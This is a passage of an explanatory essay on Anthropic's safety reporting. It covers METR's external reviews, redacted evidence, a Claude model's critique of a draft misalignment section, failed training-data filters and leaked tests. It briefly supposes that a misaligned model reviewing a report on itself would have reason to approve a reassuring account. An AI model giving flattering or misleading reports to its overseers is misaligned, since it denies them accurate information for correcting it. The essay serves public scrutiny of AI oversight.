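METR appears willing to criticise Anthropic. It faulted the company's evidence in May and October, and disputed its account of the threshold in November. However, it agreed with the overall rating each time. This is consistent with the ratings being right, but also with METR being reluctant to contradict Anthropic where it matters most. The published reviews aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

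Publishing the evidence would let readers judge METR's reasoning without having to trust its independence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' safety claims are currently too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should concentrate on producing public evidence. Publishing it would also make it harder for a company to benefit from choosing a friendly evaluator. Six weeks after Cotra's piece, Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from METR's report.

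### Claude's criticisms of the draft

Anthropic also had its own model Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of the misalignment section. Staff gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to look for misrepresentations, omissions and excessive redactions. The 24-minute review acknowledged the conflict of interest in having a Claude model assess a report on Claude models, and described the section as candid and largely faithful.

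The review also contained three criticisms, which Anthropic published. One part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A system for keeping certain material out of training data had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked into that data. Anthropic had also completely redacted an incident that, according to the review, was among the most informative about the model's alignment and could have been described more abstractly.

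Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worth addressing the first two in more detail, but it published the report anyway. Praise from the model is weak evidence because a misaligned model would have a reason to approve a reassuring report. The criticisms are more useful because they identify specific failures and omissions that Anthropic's staff could check. Outsiders can't see the redacted incident, so they can't judge whether it would have changed the rating.

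### Two readings of the disclosure

On a favourable reading, voluntary disclosure worked. Anthropic revealed an embarrassing failure, quantified it, corrected an earlier rating and published criticisms of its own report. It did so partly to encourage other developers to look for the same gap. thezvi, who was at first sceptical of the reports and still finds many of their arguments weak, credits Anthropic with revealing alarming facts it did not have to disclose.

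On a sceptical reading, the episode shows how much depends on the company. Anthropic decided which risks to list, what the thresholds meant, who could review the reports and what the public could read. It published a rating in February while the filters were still off, and outsiders had no way to discover the mistake. Disclosing the gap after closing it was also much easier for the company than disclosing it while it was open, although immediate publication could have helped an attacker.

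Both readings are consistent with what Anthropic published. The reports are good evidence that the company will sometimes disclose facts that make it look bad, but they can't show how many such facts it has withheld or failed to find. The sceptics are right that, even if the company is candid, someone outside it still needs to check the list of risks.

The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so Anthropic compares well with other developers, at least on openness. Rivals' filters may also have failed to run everywhere, but a company that never looked for such a gap would have nothing to report. If customers and regulators judged companies only by disclosed failures, they would penalise Anthropic for having looked.
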